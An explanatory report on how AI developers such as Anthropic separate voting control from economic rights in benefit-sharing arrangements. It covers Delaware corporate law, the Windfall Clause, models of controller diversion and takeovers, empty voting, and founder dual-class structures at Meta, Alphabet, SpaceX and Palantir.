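# Separating voting control from economic rights in AI benefit arrangements

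## What a share contains and what a sharing commitment needs

A share in a company usually combines a claim on the company's money with a vote. Company lawyers have long designed shares that carry only one of these rights or combine them in different proportions, often so that founders could raise money and stay in charge. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same methods alongside a sharing commitment, meaning a promise, pledge or transfer that gives part of the wealth from AI to people outside the company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and has no claim on profits, while the Public Benefit Fund has about 5% of the shares and no general vote.

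Whether a sharing commitment survives depends partly on who has the votes and who has the money. There might be a takeover, in which an outsider gains control of the company by buying shares or votes or by winning an election. There might also be capture, in which the people who already hold power, or those they depend on, turn the company away from its stated purpose. A safeguard against takeover may not prevent capture. The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, since Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated there.

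### The parts of a share

A share's economic rights are its claim on dividends, on the proceeds of a sale, and on whatever remains for shareholders if the company winds up. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, directors "may declare and pay" dividends out of surplus (roughly, net assets above a fixed capital figure) or, if there is no surplus, out of recent profits, but they don't have to. Someone with 5% of the shares therefore has a claim to 5% of whatever dividends the board chooses to pay, and a fast-growing company may pay none for years.

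In the meantime the holder can sell, since shares are personal property and normally transferable. Selling may be the only way for a charity to turn stock into grants. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, said in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) that a listed company's donations might come from share sales, or perhaps later from cash dividends.

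Voting rights let shareholders elect directors and approve matters that are put to them. The default in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter is one vote per share. Board seats, unlike money, are not divided in proportion to shares. Directors are elected by plurality, so a shareholder with 50.1% of the votes can fill every seat on a board of seven. A charter may soften this with cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. Anyone with more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes can then be sure of one seat out of *n*, which takes a little over 12.5% for a board of seven. Without cumulative voting, a 5% stake brings its holder 5% of the money but almost no power in a contested election.

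Control means the power to choose most of the board or to decide most shareholder votes. These two powers can belong to different holders, as they do at Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a trust that elects four of seven directors and a founders' company that holds a majority of the general vote.

Shareholders can also inspect the company's books and sue, and both rights matter to anyone relying on a promise. To inspect the books, they must make a sworn written demand in good faith and for a purpose reasonably related to their interest as shareholders. They can then get board minutes, the papers directors saw, annual accounts for three years and a few other documents. To see more, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are necessary. They can sue over a wrong to themselves or bring a derivative suit on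 the company's behalf, in which any damages normally go to the company.

These rights come together by default, but a company can separate them in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. It can create classes of stock with "full or limited, or no voting powers" and with different claims on its money. It can also make a class's rights depend on outside facts, so that votes begin, grow or lapse on a set date, after an event or when a named body decides. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the charter can let one class elect particular directors, and only that class can remove them without cause. If one of them leaves, the remaining directors elected by that class may choose the replacement, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Other shareholders cannot fill those seats without a charter change, however much stock they own.

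The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter entitles each class of shares, even a nonvoting one, to vote separately on an amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights. This vote protects the class's rights but not their value. A board that stops paying dividends does not change any of the class's rights, so the holders get no vote on that decision.

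### Who can give the company's money away

Shareholders elect the board, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and managers handle the daily work. Each group would share benefits in a different way.

Managers can give through the business itself, within the authority the board has delegated to them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions among the things the company does for its mission. The board decides on large gifts. The Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter expressly allows companies to donate for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes. In the early years of the corporation, lawyers regarded charitable donations as beyond a board's power, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122*, part of an online law textbook. Courts now apply the business judgment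 rule, under which they defer heavily to directors' view of what is good for the company. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) explains that courts can uphold a gift even if the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. The board can also issue new shares, up to the number the charter authorizes, in return for cash, property or some other benefit to the company.

Shareholders have the least direct power over the company's money. They cannot normally order a gift or a dividend without the directors' approval. They can replace the directors, and they can accept or reject a charter amendment once the board has proposed it. Otherwise, a shareholder can give away only their own shares and any dividends on them. Whoever elects most of the board therefore chooses who decides on company giving, though sitting directors can resist and delay the change. Delaware law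 lets a company split its board into as many as three groups and elect one group a year. Shareholders can then remove directors early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, so replacing most of a board split three ways can take two annual elections.

### The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary company must justify what they give away by some benefit to the company. This requirement is less strict for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the benefit named in its charter is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity,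 according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for a stock market listing.

Those words don't require anyone to hand out money, and they set no formula for the balance. A director meets the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board could probably meet that standard whether it gave away a tenth of its profits or nothing.

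Enforcement is narrower still. The public cannot sue, because directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Shareholders in an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, as Open Casebook points out, so the special form makes this kind of suit harder to bring.

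The threshold for suing is still low for a very large listed company. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) charged in its November offering, $2 million comes to about 24,100 shares, and the threshold does not depend on whether those shares vote. A modest foundation could buy enough shares to sue. Winning would be harder, because the test is lenient toward directors. Unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so clauses can excuse directors from paying damages for it.

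Only a company's shareholders can sue it for giving too little, and they are a strange choice of enforcer because the company would be giving away their money. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to stop a company from doing unauthorized business, but a narrow reading of a public purpose is unlikely to count as that.

Two more features weaken the form as a guarantee. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Under Delaware law, it can also give up its status with a board proposal and a majority of the votes, unless its charter requires more.

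### From the Windfall Clause to gifts of shares

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted something firmer than a broad purpose. Under their Windfall Clause, an AI company would commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. The donation would be calculated in brackets, like income tax, based on profits as a share of gross world product (the total output of the world economy). The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

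In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on profits from there to $2.68 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues' argument depends largely on timing. They want companies to sign before any of them has a serious chance of making such profits, because a promise that will probably never fall due costs little today. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching that level and then paying every year forever, they estimate the expected present cost at about $650 million. (Discounting the same payments from 2019 at their 10% rate gives closer to $1 billion, which does not change the point.) The largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave about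 $414 million in comparable dollars. Since courts judge a board's decision by what it knew at the time, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause should be lawful even if the eventual bill is enormous. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when granted and later brought a pre-tax gain of over $5.3 billion.

"The Windfall Clause" concedes that taxing the windfall might be better overall. It argues for the clause on the grounds that it requires the agreement of individual companies rather than a political majority, and that the money could cross borders more easily than most tax revenue does.

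A clause of this kind is a promise to pay and doesn't change who holds the shares or votes. Newer commitments often involve stock. An owner can pledge their own shares, as Elon Musk has done with SpaceX shares for children across America, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026). Or the company can transfer shares to a body with a public purpose, as with Anthropic's fund. A promise to pay makes the recipient a creditor at best, and an owner's pledge may give them nothing until the owner acts. A completed transfer gives whoever receives the stock property, with whatever rights the charter attaches to it. Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to settle how their plans would work, how open they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

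### How a commitment fails

The payer may refuse to pay. A contract protects against this better than an announcement does, because the other party can sue if the payer breaks it. Delaware law lets a company contract with a current or prospective shareholder to take specified actions, or to get someone's consent before acting, provided the terms do not contradict the charter. However, a payer can sometimes refuse without breaching anything. For example, Anthropic's fund can receive a further 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but only at the board's discretion.

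A company can move value out of reach before the recipients' claim applies to it. If it owes a share of its profits, it can overpay a supplier that its controller owns, or book the profits in an affiliate that did not sign the commitment. Finance writers call this kind of diversion tunnelling, and O'Keefe and colleagues raise it as a concern about loopholes and "strategic accounting practices." Delaware law protects most deals with a controlling shareholder from legal challenge if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves them, if disinterested shareholders approve them, or if the terms are fair. People waiting for a donation have no part in either approval.

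A company can amend a promise in its charter if the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the votes approve it, along with any class entitled to its own vote. The company can require a larger majority for a given change, and then only that larger majority can remove the requirement. A board resolution may be enough to change a promise in a policy document.

If control passes to a buyer, existing contracts would normally still bind the company, but the buyer would choose the directors, who decide on dividends, donations and everything else the commitment left open.

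The body that holds the shares may also be captured. Trustees who are supposed to watch the managers can come to rely on them for information or reappointment. A fund can own stock outright and still spend the proceeds on whatever suits the company that set it up. In both cases the shares don't change hands, so a shareholder register would not show the problem.

A person's exposure to each of these failures depends on whether they have votes, economic rights, both, or neither. Anthropic has classes of stock for the first three combinations. Most people who might benefit from a sharing commitment have neither votes nor economic rights.

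| | Economic rights | No economic rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | Anthropic's Class A share, with one vote and a full claim on profits | Anthropic's Class T share, through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board |
| **No general vote** | Anthropic's Class N share, with the same claim on profits as Class A | A member of the public who hopes to benefit from Anthropic's stated purpose and owns no stock |

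## How splitting votes from money changes incentives

Someone who controls a company receives a fraction of whatever goes to all shareholders, based on the shares they own. Their position may also bring gains that the other owners don't share, such as prestige, an inflated salary, or the chance to buy company assets cheaply through another business. Economists call these gains the private benefits of control. When a company separates votes from economic rights, a controller can keep all the private benefits while receiving a much smaller fraction of what goes to shareholders. That changes which deals they will accept and how much they lose when the company gives money away.

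### Diversion

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, modelled controllers whom no outsider can remove and who own a fraction *a* of the economic rights. Suppose such a controller can make a private gain *B* from a deal that costs the shareholders as a group *L*. Only *a* × *L* of that cost falls on the controller, so if they think only of money they will do the deal whenever

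*B* > *a* × *L*.

Suppose the controller's other business sells the company overpriced and unsuitable equipment, which brings the controller $10 million and costs the shareholders $50 million. A controller with 30% of the economic rights would lose $15 million through their shares, so they would refuse the deal. A controller with 2% would lose only $1 million, so they would accept. The threshold is 20%, which is the controller's gain (*B*) divided by the shareholders' loss (*L*). Because $10 million of the shareholders' loss goes to the controller, the deal destroys the other $40 million.

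| Controller's economic rights | Controller's part of a $50 million loss | Does the deal for $10 million? | Largest shareholder loss they would accept for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 million | No | $20 million |
| 30% | $15 million | No | $33 million |
| 10% | $5 million | Yes | $100 million |
| 2% | $1 million | Yes | $500 million |

The last column is *B* divided by *a*, so it rises faster and faster as the stake shrinks. Bebchuk and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two projects, where the worse one gives the controller extra private benefits equal to 3% of its value. A controller with half the economic rights picks the worse project only if the better one is worth less than 3% more, but with a tenth of the rights, that threshold rises to 27%. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) argue that controllers with small stakes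 already dominate some of the largest American companies, and that their numbers will grow.

Dual-class shares are the simplest way to control a company with a small share of its economic rights (*a*), but a chain of companies also works. Someone who owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of a third, can control the third with 12.5% of its economic rights. The same inequality applies to both structures.

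The model of Bebchuk and colleagues leaves out the things that restrain real controllers. Courts and disclosure rules can make private benefits smaller or riskier to take. Controllers who will need to raise more money also have to protect their reputations, because investors pay less for shares in a company whose controller has looted before. Bebchuk and colleagues cite South African research in which controlling shareholders with better reputations tended to hold smaller stakes, perhaps because investors accepted a good reputation in place of ownership. They also point out that controllers seldom cut their stakes as far as the law allows, which the model does not explain. They calculate how large the losses could be, and leave measuring the actual losses to later studies of dual-class and similar companies.

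A lower share price can also protect investors. Burkart and Lee (2008), in *One Share - One Vote*, a survey of the theory, observe that buyers who expect a controller to divert money will pay less for the shares and can still earn a fair return. The people a sharing commitment is meant to help don't have this protection, because they didn't buy shares at a discount. If a controller diverts money from a company whose shares a public fund holds, the fund has less to spend.

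### Payouts and gifts

A controller can also hurt the other shareholders without taking anything, by never paying out. The controller gets only a fraction *a* of each dividend but keeps the whole private benefit of whatever stays inside the company. Suppose a business unit brings its controller private benefits worth 5% of its value, and the proceeds of selling it would be distributed to shareholders. A controller with half the economic rights would want a price at least 5% above the unit's value, while one with a tenth would want at least 45% above. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore predict that companies of this kind will tend to expand, keep their cash and hold back distributions. A fund that owns shares without a general vote, like Anthropic's, has to account for that tendency if it hopes to rely on dividends.

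By contrast, when the company gives an amount *P* to people outside it, the shareholders together lose *P*, and a controller with a fraction *a* of the economic rights loses *a* × *P*. A $50 million gift costs a controller with a 30% economic stake $15 million and one with a 2% stake $1 million. In the Windfall Clause's worked example, where a company owes $488 billion, the payment would cost the controller about $146 billion with a 30% stake and a little under $10 billion with a 2% stake, before tax.

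The diversion formula also applies to gifts, with the gift as the shareholders' loss. The controller will give whenever they value what they get in return, such as satisfaction, a better reputation or influence over the recipient, at more than their share of that loss, *a* × *P*. A small stake makes a controller both more careless with the company's money and more willing to give it to a good cause. Increasing the stake to give them a reason to protect the company's value therefore also makes sharing more expensive for them.

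Whether beneficiaries should want a controller with a large economic stake depends on the form of the commitment. A public fund that owns shares gains and loses along with the other shareholders, so it should want a controller with plenty of money at stake. People waiting for the company to donate would do better with a controller who bears little of the cost, but such a controller could just as cheaply have the company endow a charity run by friends. If the company canceled a promised $50 million gift and kept the money for all shareholders, a controller who owned 2% would gain only $1 million. The controller could gain more by canceling the gift and then diverting the money, so that is the greater temptation.

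A contract can make the controller's stake matter less. Bebchuk and colleagues compare outside shareholders with lenders, whose fixed claim comes ahead of the shareholders' and whose contract places many restrictions on the company. If the company breaks the contract, the lenders can demand early repayment and go after its assets. They suggest that a controller might even borrow to show that they don't intend to take the company's value for themselves. A company could write a sharing commitment as a debt with a due date and a penalty. But a fixed sum doesn't grow if the company becomes enormously valuable, and creative accounting can reduce a sum tied to profits.

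### Takeovers

The discussion so far has assumed that the controller cannot be removed. In 1988 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked whether the better owner wins when control is up for sale. Their argument can be illustrated with a few made-up numbers.

Under the incumbent, a company's shares are worth 100 in total. Under a rival they would be worth 80. Control brings the incumbent private benefits of 5 and would bring the rival 15, so the company is worth 105 in the incumbent's hands and 95 in the rival's. The company has a voting class of shares, which carries a fraction *s* of the economic rights, and a nonvoting class, which carries the rest. Neither side bids for the nonvoting shares, because they don't help to win control. The most each side will pay for the voting class is its value under that side's management plus the private benefits:

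- incumbent: 100*s* + 5
- rival: 80*s* + 15

The rival wins if 80*s* + 15 is greater than 100*s* + 5, which happens whenever *s* is below one half.

With one vote on every share, *s* is 1, and the incumbent outbids the rival by 105 to 95. If all the votes are instead in a class with a quarter of the economic rights, the incumbent can offer 30 and the rival 35, so the rival wins by paying slightly more than 30. The voting shareholders gain about 5, since their shares were worth 25 under the incumbent. The nonvoting shareholders, who had no say in the outcome, see the value of their shares drop from 75 to 60. Shareholders as a group lose about 10.

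In principle, the nonvoting shareholders could have prevented this by paying the voting shareholders 12, which would have beaten the rival's best offer and still cost less than the 15 they lost. Burkart and Lee (2007), in *The One Share - One Vote Debate*, an earlier version of their survey, explain that if everyone had full information and could trade votes without friction, control would end up in the best hands however the company had first allotted the votes. But thousands of scattered shareholders can't organize such a payment, and the future recipients of a donation, who may not know they will be recipients, have even less chance of doing so.

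The example assumes that everyone knows all four values, bidding costs nothing, both sides can raise the cash, neither owns shares at the start, and the voting shares belong to many small holders who sell to the higher bidder. It also assumes that the worse manager has the larger private benefits. If the incumbent's private benefits were 15 and the rival's were 5, the incumbent would win at any value of *s*.

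The same numbers apply when one person already holds most of the votes and negotiates a sale. Control is worth 35 to a founder with 30% of the economic rights (30 plus private benefits of 5). The rival values it at 39, so the two can agree on a price even though the company will be worth less afterward. Some legal systems require the buyer to offer every shareholder the same terms. The rival could then pay at most 95 for the whole company, and the founder would refuse to sell because 30% of that is only 28.5. The rule can also block good sales. A buyer who would make the company worth 113 in all could offer the founder at most 33.9, which is still less than 35.

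### Whether one share, one vote is best

The bidding contest supports one share, one vote, as does other work from the same period. Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, derive conditions under which one vote per share and a simple majority are the best rule for society. They also show that an entrepreneur, if allowed, would instead put all the votes in one security and all the money in another.

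Suppose the shares would be worth 100 under the incumbent and 120 under a better rival, and control would bring private benefits of 5 to the incumbent or 15 to the rival. With ordinary shares, the holders get 120, because they won't sell for less than the shares would be worth under the rival. If the votes were a separate security, the rival would also have to outbid the incumbent's 5 for them, and the original owners would collect 125. Founders can therefore profit from splitting votes from money even if it is a bad rule overall, so their choosing it is weak evidence that it serves anyone else. In the first example, votes with no money attached would go to the worse rival, who values them at 15 against the incumbent's 5. Harris and Raviv (1989) concluded in *The Design of Securities* that a single voting security maximizes the value of the firm.

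Burkart and Lee are more doubtful about a general rule. If there is only one bidder, small shareholders may all refuse to sell for less than the shares will be worth after the takeover. The bidder then makes no profit on the shares and may not bid, even if the takeover would have improved the company. Nonvoting shares can help because the bidder has to buy less of the company and has more to gain from private benefits, which pay for the bid. The shareholders then get a better manager, but one who also takes more private benefits. Single bids are common. Of the American tender offer contests between 1971 and 1990, 62% had only one bid.

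One share, one vote doesn't always keep out a bad bidder either. In the earlier example, the shares fall from 100 to 80 under the rival. If the rival bids 85 for all the shares and the incumbent can't make a counteroffer, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed will take 85 rather than be left with shares worth 80. If all the shareholders expect it to succeed, they will all sell, even though they would have been better off if they had all refused.

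All these models count value to shareholders and controllers. A sharing commitment gives some of the value to other people, which can reverse the result. Hart and Zingales (2016) argue in *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* that a company run for its shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, may not survive in an unrestrained takeover market. The bidding formula shows the problem in a simple case. Suppose a company's shares would be worth 100, but the incumbent plans to give away 10, so they trade at 90. The incumbent's only private benefit is keeping this promise, which it values at 5. A rival with no private benefits would cancel the gift. If the voting class carries a fraction *s* of the economic rights, the incumbent will pay up to 90*s* + 5 for it and the rival up to 100*s*. With one share, one vote, *s* is 1, so the rival wins by 100 to 95 and the recipients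 get nothing. If *s* is less than one half, the incumbent wins and the recipients get the gift.

In the earlier example, a voting class that small let the worse rival take control. Concentrating the votes gives more weight to bidders' motives other than the share price, and in the formula, a wish to loot the company counts the same as a wish to keep a promise. Neither bid includes the 10 that the recipients stand to receive. If the commitment were a binding debt, it would cost the rival just as much, so it would need less protection from the voting structure.

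### A trustee with no money at stake

Nearly everyone in these models owns part of the company or wants to buy it. A trustee who elects directors could instead have no economic rights and be unable to sell the votes or profit from using them. Both *a* and *B* are then zero, so both sides of the diversion formula are zero, and the trustee has no financial reason to prefer one outcome to another. The trustee loses nothing if the company wastes $50 million or makes a gift of any size, and gains nothing by preventing the waste. A rival can't outbid anyone for the votes, because the trustee may not sell them.

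A trustee's votes are much like the votes-only security that Harris and Raviv's entrepreneur would want to issue. On an open market, such votes would go to whoever could gain the most from control. The ban on selling matters because it stops the wrong bidder from buying them.

However, a trustee with no economic stake stays indifferent only while they have nothing to gain privately. When *a* is zero, *B* > *a* × *L* holds for any private gain, however small, and any loss to the shareholders, however large. A controller with 2% of the economic rights would refuse to cause a loss of more than $500 million for a gain of $10 million. A trustee who hopes that the managers will renew their appointment or find them a job later has no such limit, which in theory makes them a worse controller than any owner in the table. The trustee's private benefits therefore need to stay at zero, and fees, status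 and friendships make that hard.

Economic rights also affect how much effort shareholders put into oversight. Burkart and Lee describe a large shareholder who can pay to stop managers from diverting money. If the managers are about to take $50 million and stopping them would cost the shareholder $10 million, the shareholder will step in only if they own more than 20% of the economic rights. Extra votes make stepping in easier, because the shareholder needs fewer allies, but the economic rights make it worthwhile. A trustee has no financial reason to make the effort. Reading the accounts closely, hiring independent advisers and quarrelling with a chief executive are all unpleasant or expensive, and a trustee who avoids them leaves the managers in charge.

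Actual trustees do have motives, which may include belief in the company's stated purpose or concern about what people will think of them. An economist could count these as private benefits, a category that already includes prestige in the models. But the theory then implies only that trustees do what they prefer, which is no use until someone finds out what they prefer, and the formulas can't supply that information.

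Trustees' incentives depend partly on selection, because whoever chooses the trustees and decides whether they stay is choosing the preferences that the models leave unspecified. Legal duties can also give trustees a reason to act, as long as somebody has the right to sue and enough information to do it. Trustees may also respond to pressure from employees, journalists, regulators or investors, though investors have less influence once the company no longer needs their money.

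The closest equivalent to such a trustee in Burkart and Lee is the holder of a priority share, which may carry the right to appoint directors or veto a merger. They see little benefit in these shares, which shield managers from takeovers and from large shareholders who might monitor them. Dutch companies typically sold theirs to foundations controlled by the directors or people friendly to them. Their argument concerns companies that exist to make money for shareholders, where nobody gains from a trustee's indifference to profit. If a company has promised to give away some of its wealth, a controller who doesn't mind the expense has some value, provided they care about keeping the promise.

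In Burkart and Lee's model, diversion is lowest under a manager who is close to the opposite of a trustee, one who owns a large block of nonvoting shares. Such a manager has a lot to lose if the company does badly and no votes to resist being replaced. Burkart and Lee find hardly any examples, because people who invest a fortune in one company usually want a say in running it.

### Empty voting

A controller's real financial stake may differ from the one on the share register. In *The New Vote Buying*, Hu and Black (2006) call it "empty voting" when an investor's voting power exceeds their economic ownership. The investor might own the shares but have passed the risk to someone else, or may never have carried it.

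A companion paper, *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2006), explains how investors separate votes from economic returns. An investor can keep shares and their votes while using an equity swap, a contract that transfers the gains, dividends and losses to a bank. An investor can also borrow shares just before the record date, the day that determines who can vote at a coming meeting, and return them soon afterward. The borrower casts the votes while the lender keeps the economic return.

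The hedge fund Perry used this kind of hedge after the drug company Mylan agreed in 2004 to buy a competitor, King Pharmaceuticals. Perry owned seven million King shares, which had risen on the news, while Mylan's had fallen. Perry then bought 9.9% of Mylan and hedged away all the risk. It could now vote for the purchase as a Mylan shareholder, and the more Mylan overpaid, the more Perry would make on King. In the diversion formula, Perry had an *a* of zero in Mylan and a large *B*. Perry never got to vote because Mylan dropped the deal over accounting problems at King.

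A voter's stake can even be negative, meaning that the voter gains when other shareholders lose. In Hong Kong in 2006, Henderson Land offered to buy out the minority shareholders of Henderson Investment at a premium, and votes from about 2.5% of the shares were enough to block the offer. Holders of 2.7% voted no, and the share price fell 17%. A hedge fund had apparently borrowed shares to vote against the offer and then sold them short, betting that the price would fall.

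Borrowed votes can also serve the other shareholders. Laxey Partners, a fund that owned about 1% of the property company British Land, borrowed another 8% before a 2002 meeting and voted for a proposal to break the company up. Hu and Black accept that borrowing votes can help where small shareholders won't take the trouble to organize.

Hu and Black collected more than 25 public examples of these practices from around the world but could not tell how many others had gone undisclosed. In a radio report by Scott (2007), Jill Fisch doubted that the practice was widespread and said that it works only where shareholder votes are binding, as in mergers and board elections. Those are also the votes most likely to decide whether a sharing commitment survives. Borrowing ordinary shares would give an outsider little influence at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders' company already have control.

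Hedging by the people already in charge may matter more. Insiders often use a collar, a pair of options that limits both their losses and their gains on shares they still own and vote. Hu and Black cite 2001 research which found that American senior executives who used collars had put them on 36% of their holdings, on average, and cut their economic ownership by 25%.

A founder with 30% of the economic rights, who refused the $50 million deal earlier, would accept it after fully hedging two-thirds of that stake, because their part of the loss would fall from $15 million to $5 million. The share register would still show 30%. A rule requiring founders to hold their shares therefore does not keep their money at risk unless it also forbids hedging.

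## Dual-class shares and founder control

Founders who want to raise money without giving up control usually issue dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes of stock with similar economic rights but different numbers of votes per share. In the standard version, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founders keep Class B shares with ten. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which all develop advanced AI, use this structure.

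### How a small stake holds a majority

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares, and its founder owns 100 million of them as Class B stock with ten votes per share. If the other shares have one vote each, the founder has 1 billion votes and everyone else has 900 million, so 10% of the shares carry 52.6% of the votes. With 90 million Class B shares, the founder would have 900 million votes against 910 million, short of a majority. If each founder share has *k* votes and every other share has one, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares for a majority, which is 9.1% with ten votes per share and 4.8% with twenty.

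A third class with no votes further lowers the minimum stake a founder needs for majority control. If half of the company's stock were nonvoting, a founder with ten-vote shares would need only about 4.5% of the total. The company can pay employees or buy other businesses with nonvoting stock without reducing the founder's voting power.

Class B shares usually turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, with exceptions for transfers to family trusts and other entities the owner controls. The buyer then gets one vote per share instead of ten, so the founder cannot transfer control to the highest bidder just by selling stock. Conversion also increases the voting power of Class B holders who don't sell. Google's parent, Alphabet (2026), reported that Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes on April 6, 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3%. If Brin sold all his Class B shares to the public, Page's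 share of the votes would rise to about 35.5%.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). His stake was 13.5% of the stock, based on the share counts in that statement. If the total number of shares stayed the same, he could sell about 111 million shares, almost a third of his holding, before losing his majority.

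Alphabet's Class B shares have about 59% of the votes but are only about 7% of all shares, and its Class C shares have no votes. The two founders, Page and Brin, own Class B shares and some of the other classes. Together they had 52.7% of the votes, so they controlled the company only if they agreed. An investor proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* put their combined ownership at less than 11%.

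SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) put Musk's stake in SpaceX at 48.4% at the end of June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the company's stock market listing, put his share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%. With that large a majority, SpaceX can pay for acquisitions in stock and he can still keep control. The Motley Fool estimated that SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor would dilute him by less than one percentage point.

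Some of Musk's votes come from shares he has not yet earned. In early 2026 the board granted him 1.3 billion Class B shares that vest, or become fully his, only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and meets other targets. For most of the shares, those targets include a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. He can vote all of them before they vest. They carry 13 billion votes, compared with 7.4 billion for all Class A shares after the offering.

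SpaceX's Class B shares also elect a majority of the board as a separate class. Pension funds objected in a letter that only a vote of those shares could remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director (Fortune, 2026). Because of this class vote, the usual 9.1% minimum does not apply. Based on the prospectus figures, people other than Musk hold roughly 480 million Class B shares. If Musk sold most of his Class B shares and they became Class A, he could still choose most of the board by keeping slightly more than 480 million, or under 4% of the company, unless another charter provision ended the arrangement first.

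### Palantir's fixed percentage

At Meta, the founder loses votes as he sells shares. The data analysis company Palantir avoided this for its founders, Peter Thiel, Alexander Karp and Stephen Cohen, by putting about a million Class F shares in a voting trust. The number of votes on those shares changes from meeting to meeting. Under the charter, Class F carries however many more votes the founders need, beyond those on their ordinary shares, to reach 49.999999% of the total.

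Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) sets out the calculation for that year's election of directors:

- Other shareholders had 2,282 million votes.
- The founders and their affiliates had 1,016 million votes from ordinary shares.
- Class F therefore received the difference, 1,266 million votes, or about 1,260 per share.

If the founders sold 10 million one-vote shares to the public, they would lose 10 million ordinary votes and other shareholders would gain them. Class F would gain 20 million votes to offset both changes. The founders and their affiliates owned about 7.1% of the stock in April 2026, but they would have had the same voting power with 6% or 5%.

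The founders' votes are capped at just under half of the total, so the other shareholders could outvote them, but only if almost every outside share voted the same way. For matters other than electing directors, the formula counts only shares represented at the meeting, so low turnout neither gives the founders a majority nor weakens them.

If at least two of the three founders give the same instruction, the trustee votes all the Class F shares that way. If no two agree on a candidate for director, the trustee withholds the votes.

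The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares Anthropic's founders' share to Palantir's arrangement. The share would fix the founders' vote at 50.1%.

| Company | Controlling holders | Part of the votes | Part of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 52.7% | Less than 11% |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 82% | 48.4% |
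| Palantir | Three founders and affiliates | Up to 49.999999% | 7.1% |

### Sunsets

A sunset ends special voting rights on a set date or after a specified event. Groupon's charter set a date, and its two main share classes became one in 2016, five years after it listed. Other charters convert a founder's shares when the founder dies or becomes permanently disabled, often after a delay of some months. Under those charters, a founder who lists a company in their twenties could keep special voting rights for half a century.

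A minimum-holding sunset takes effect when the founders' stock falls below a set level. Yelp's two classes merged in 2016 when Class B fell below 10% of the shares. Palantir's founders must together hold at least 100 million shares or other equity securities, though that minimum drops if one of them leaves the voting agreement. If they held less than the minimum, each Class F share would have ten votes, and the class's total would drop from more than a billion votes to about 10 million.

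The threshold is weaker than it may sound. In April 2026, 100 million shares was about 4.2% of Palantir. Because the threshold is a fixed number of shares, it would fall to 2.1% if the company doubled its share count. By the diversion formula, a controller with 4.2% of the economic rights would accept a loss to shareholders of up to about $240 million for a private gain of $10 million.

Investors often ask companies to set a date for ending dual-class voting. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, a pension plan proposed moving to one vote per share within seven years or another period that the board could justify. The plan said that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea the year before. Meta's board opposed the proposal, and Barchart reported that shareholders had rejected the outside investors' proposals. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them even if every other shareholder had supported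 them.

### The evidence on value

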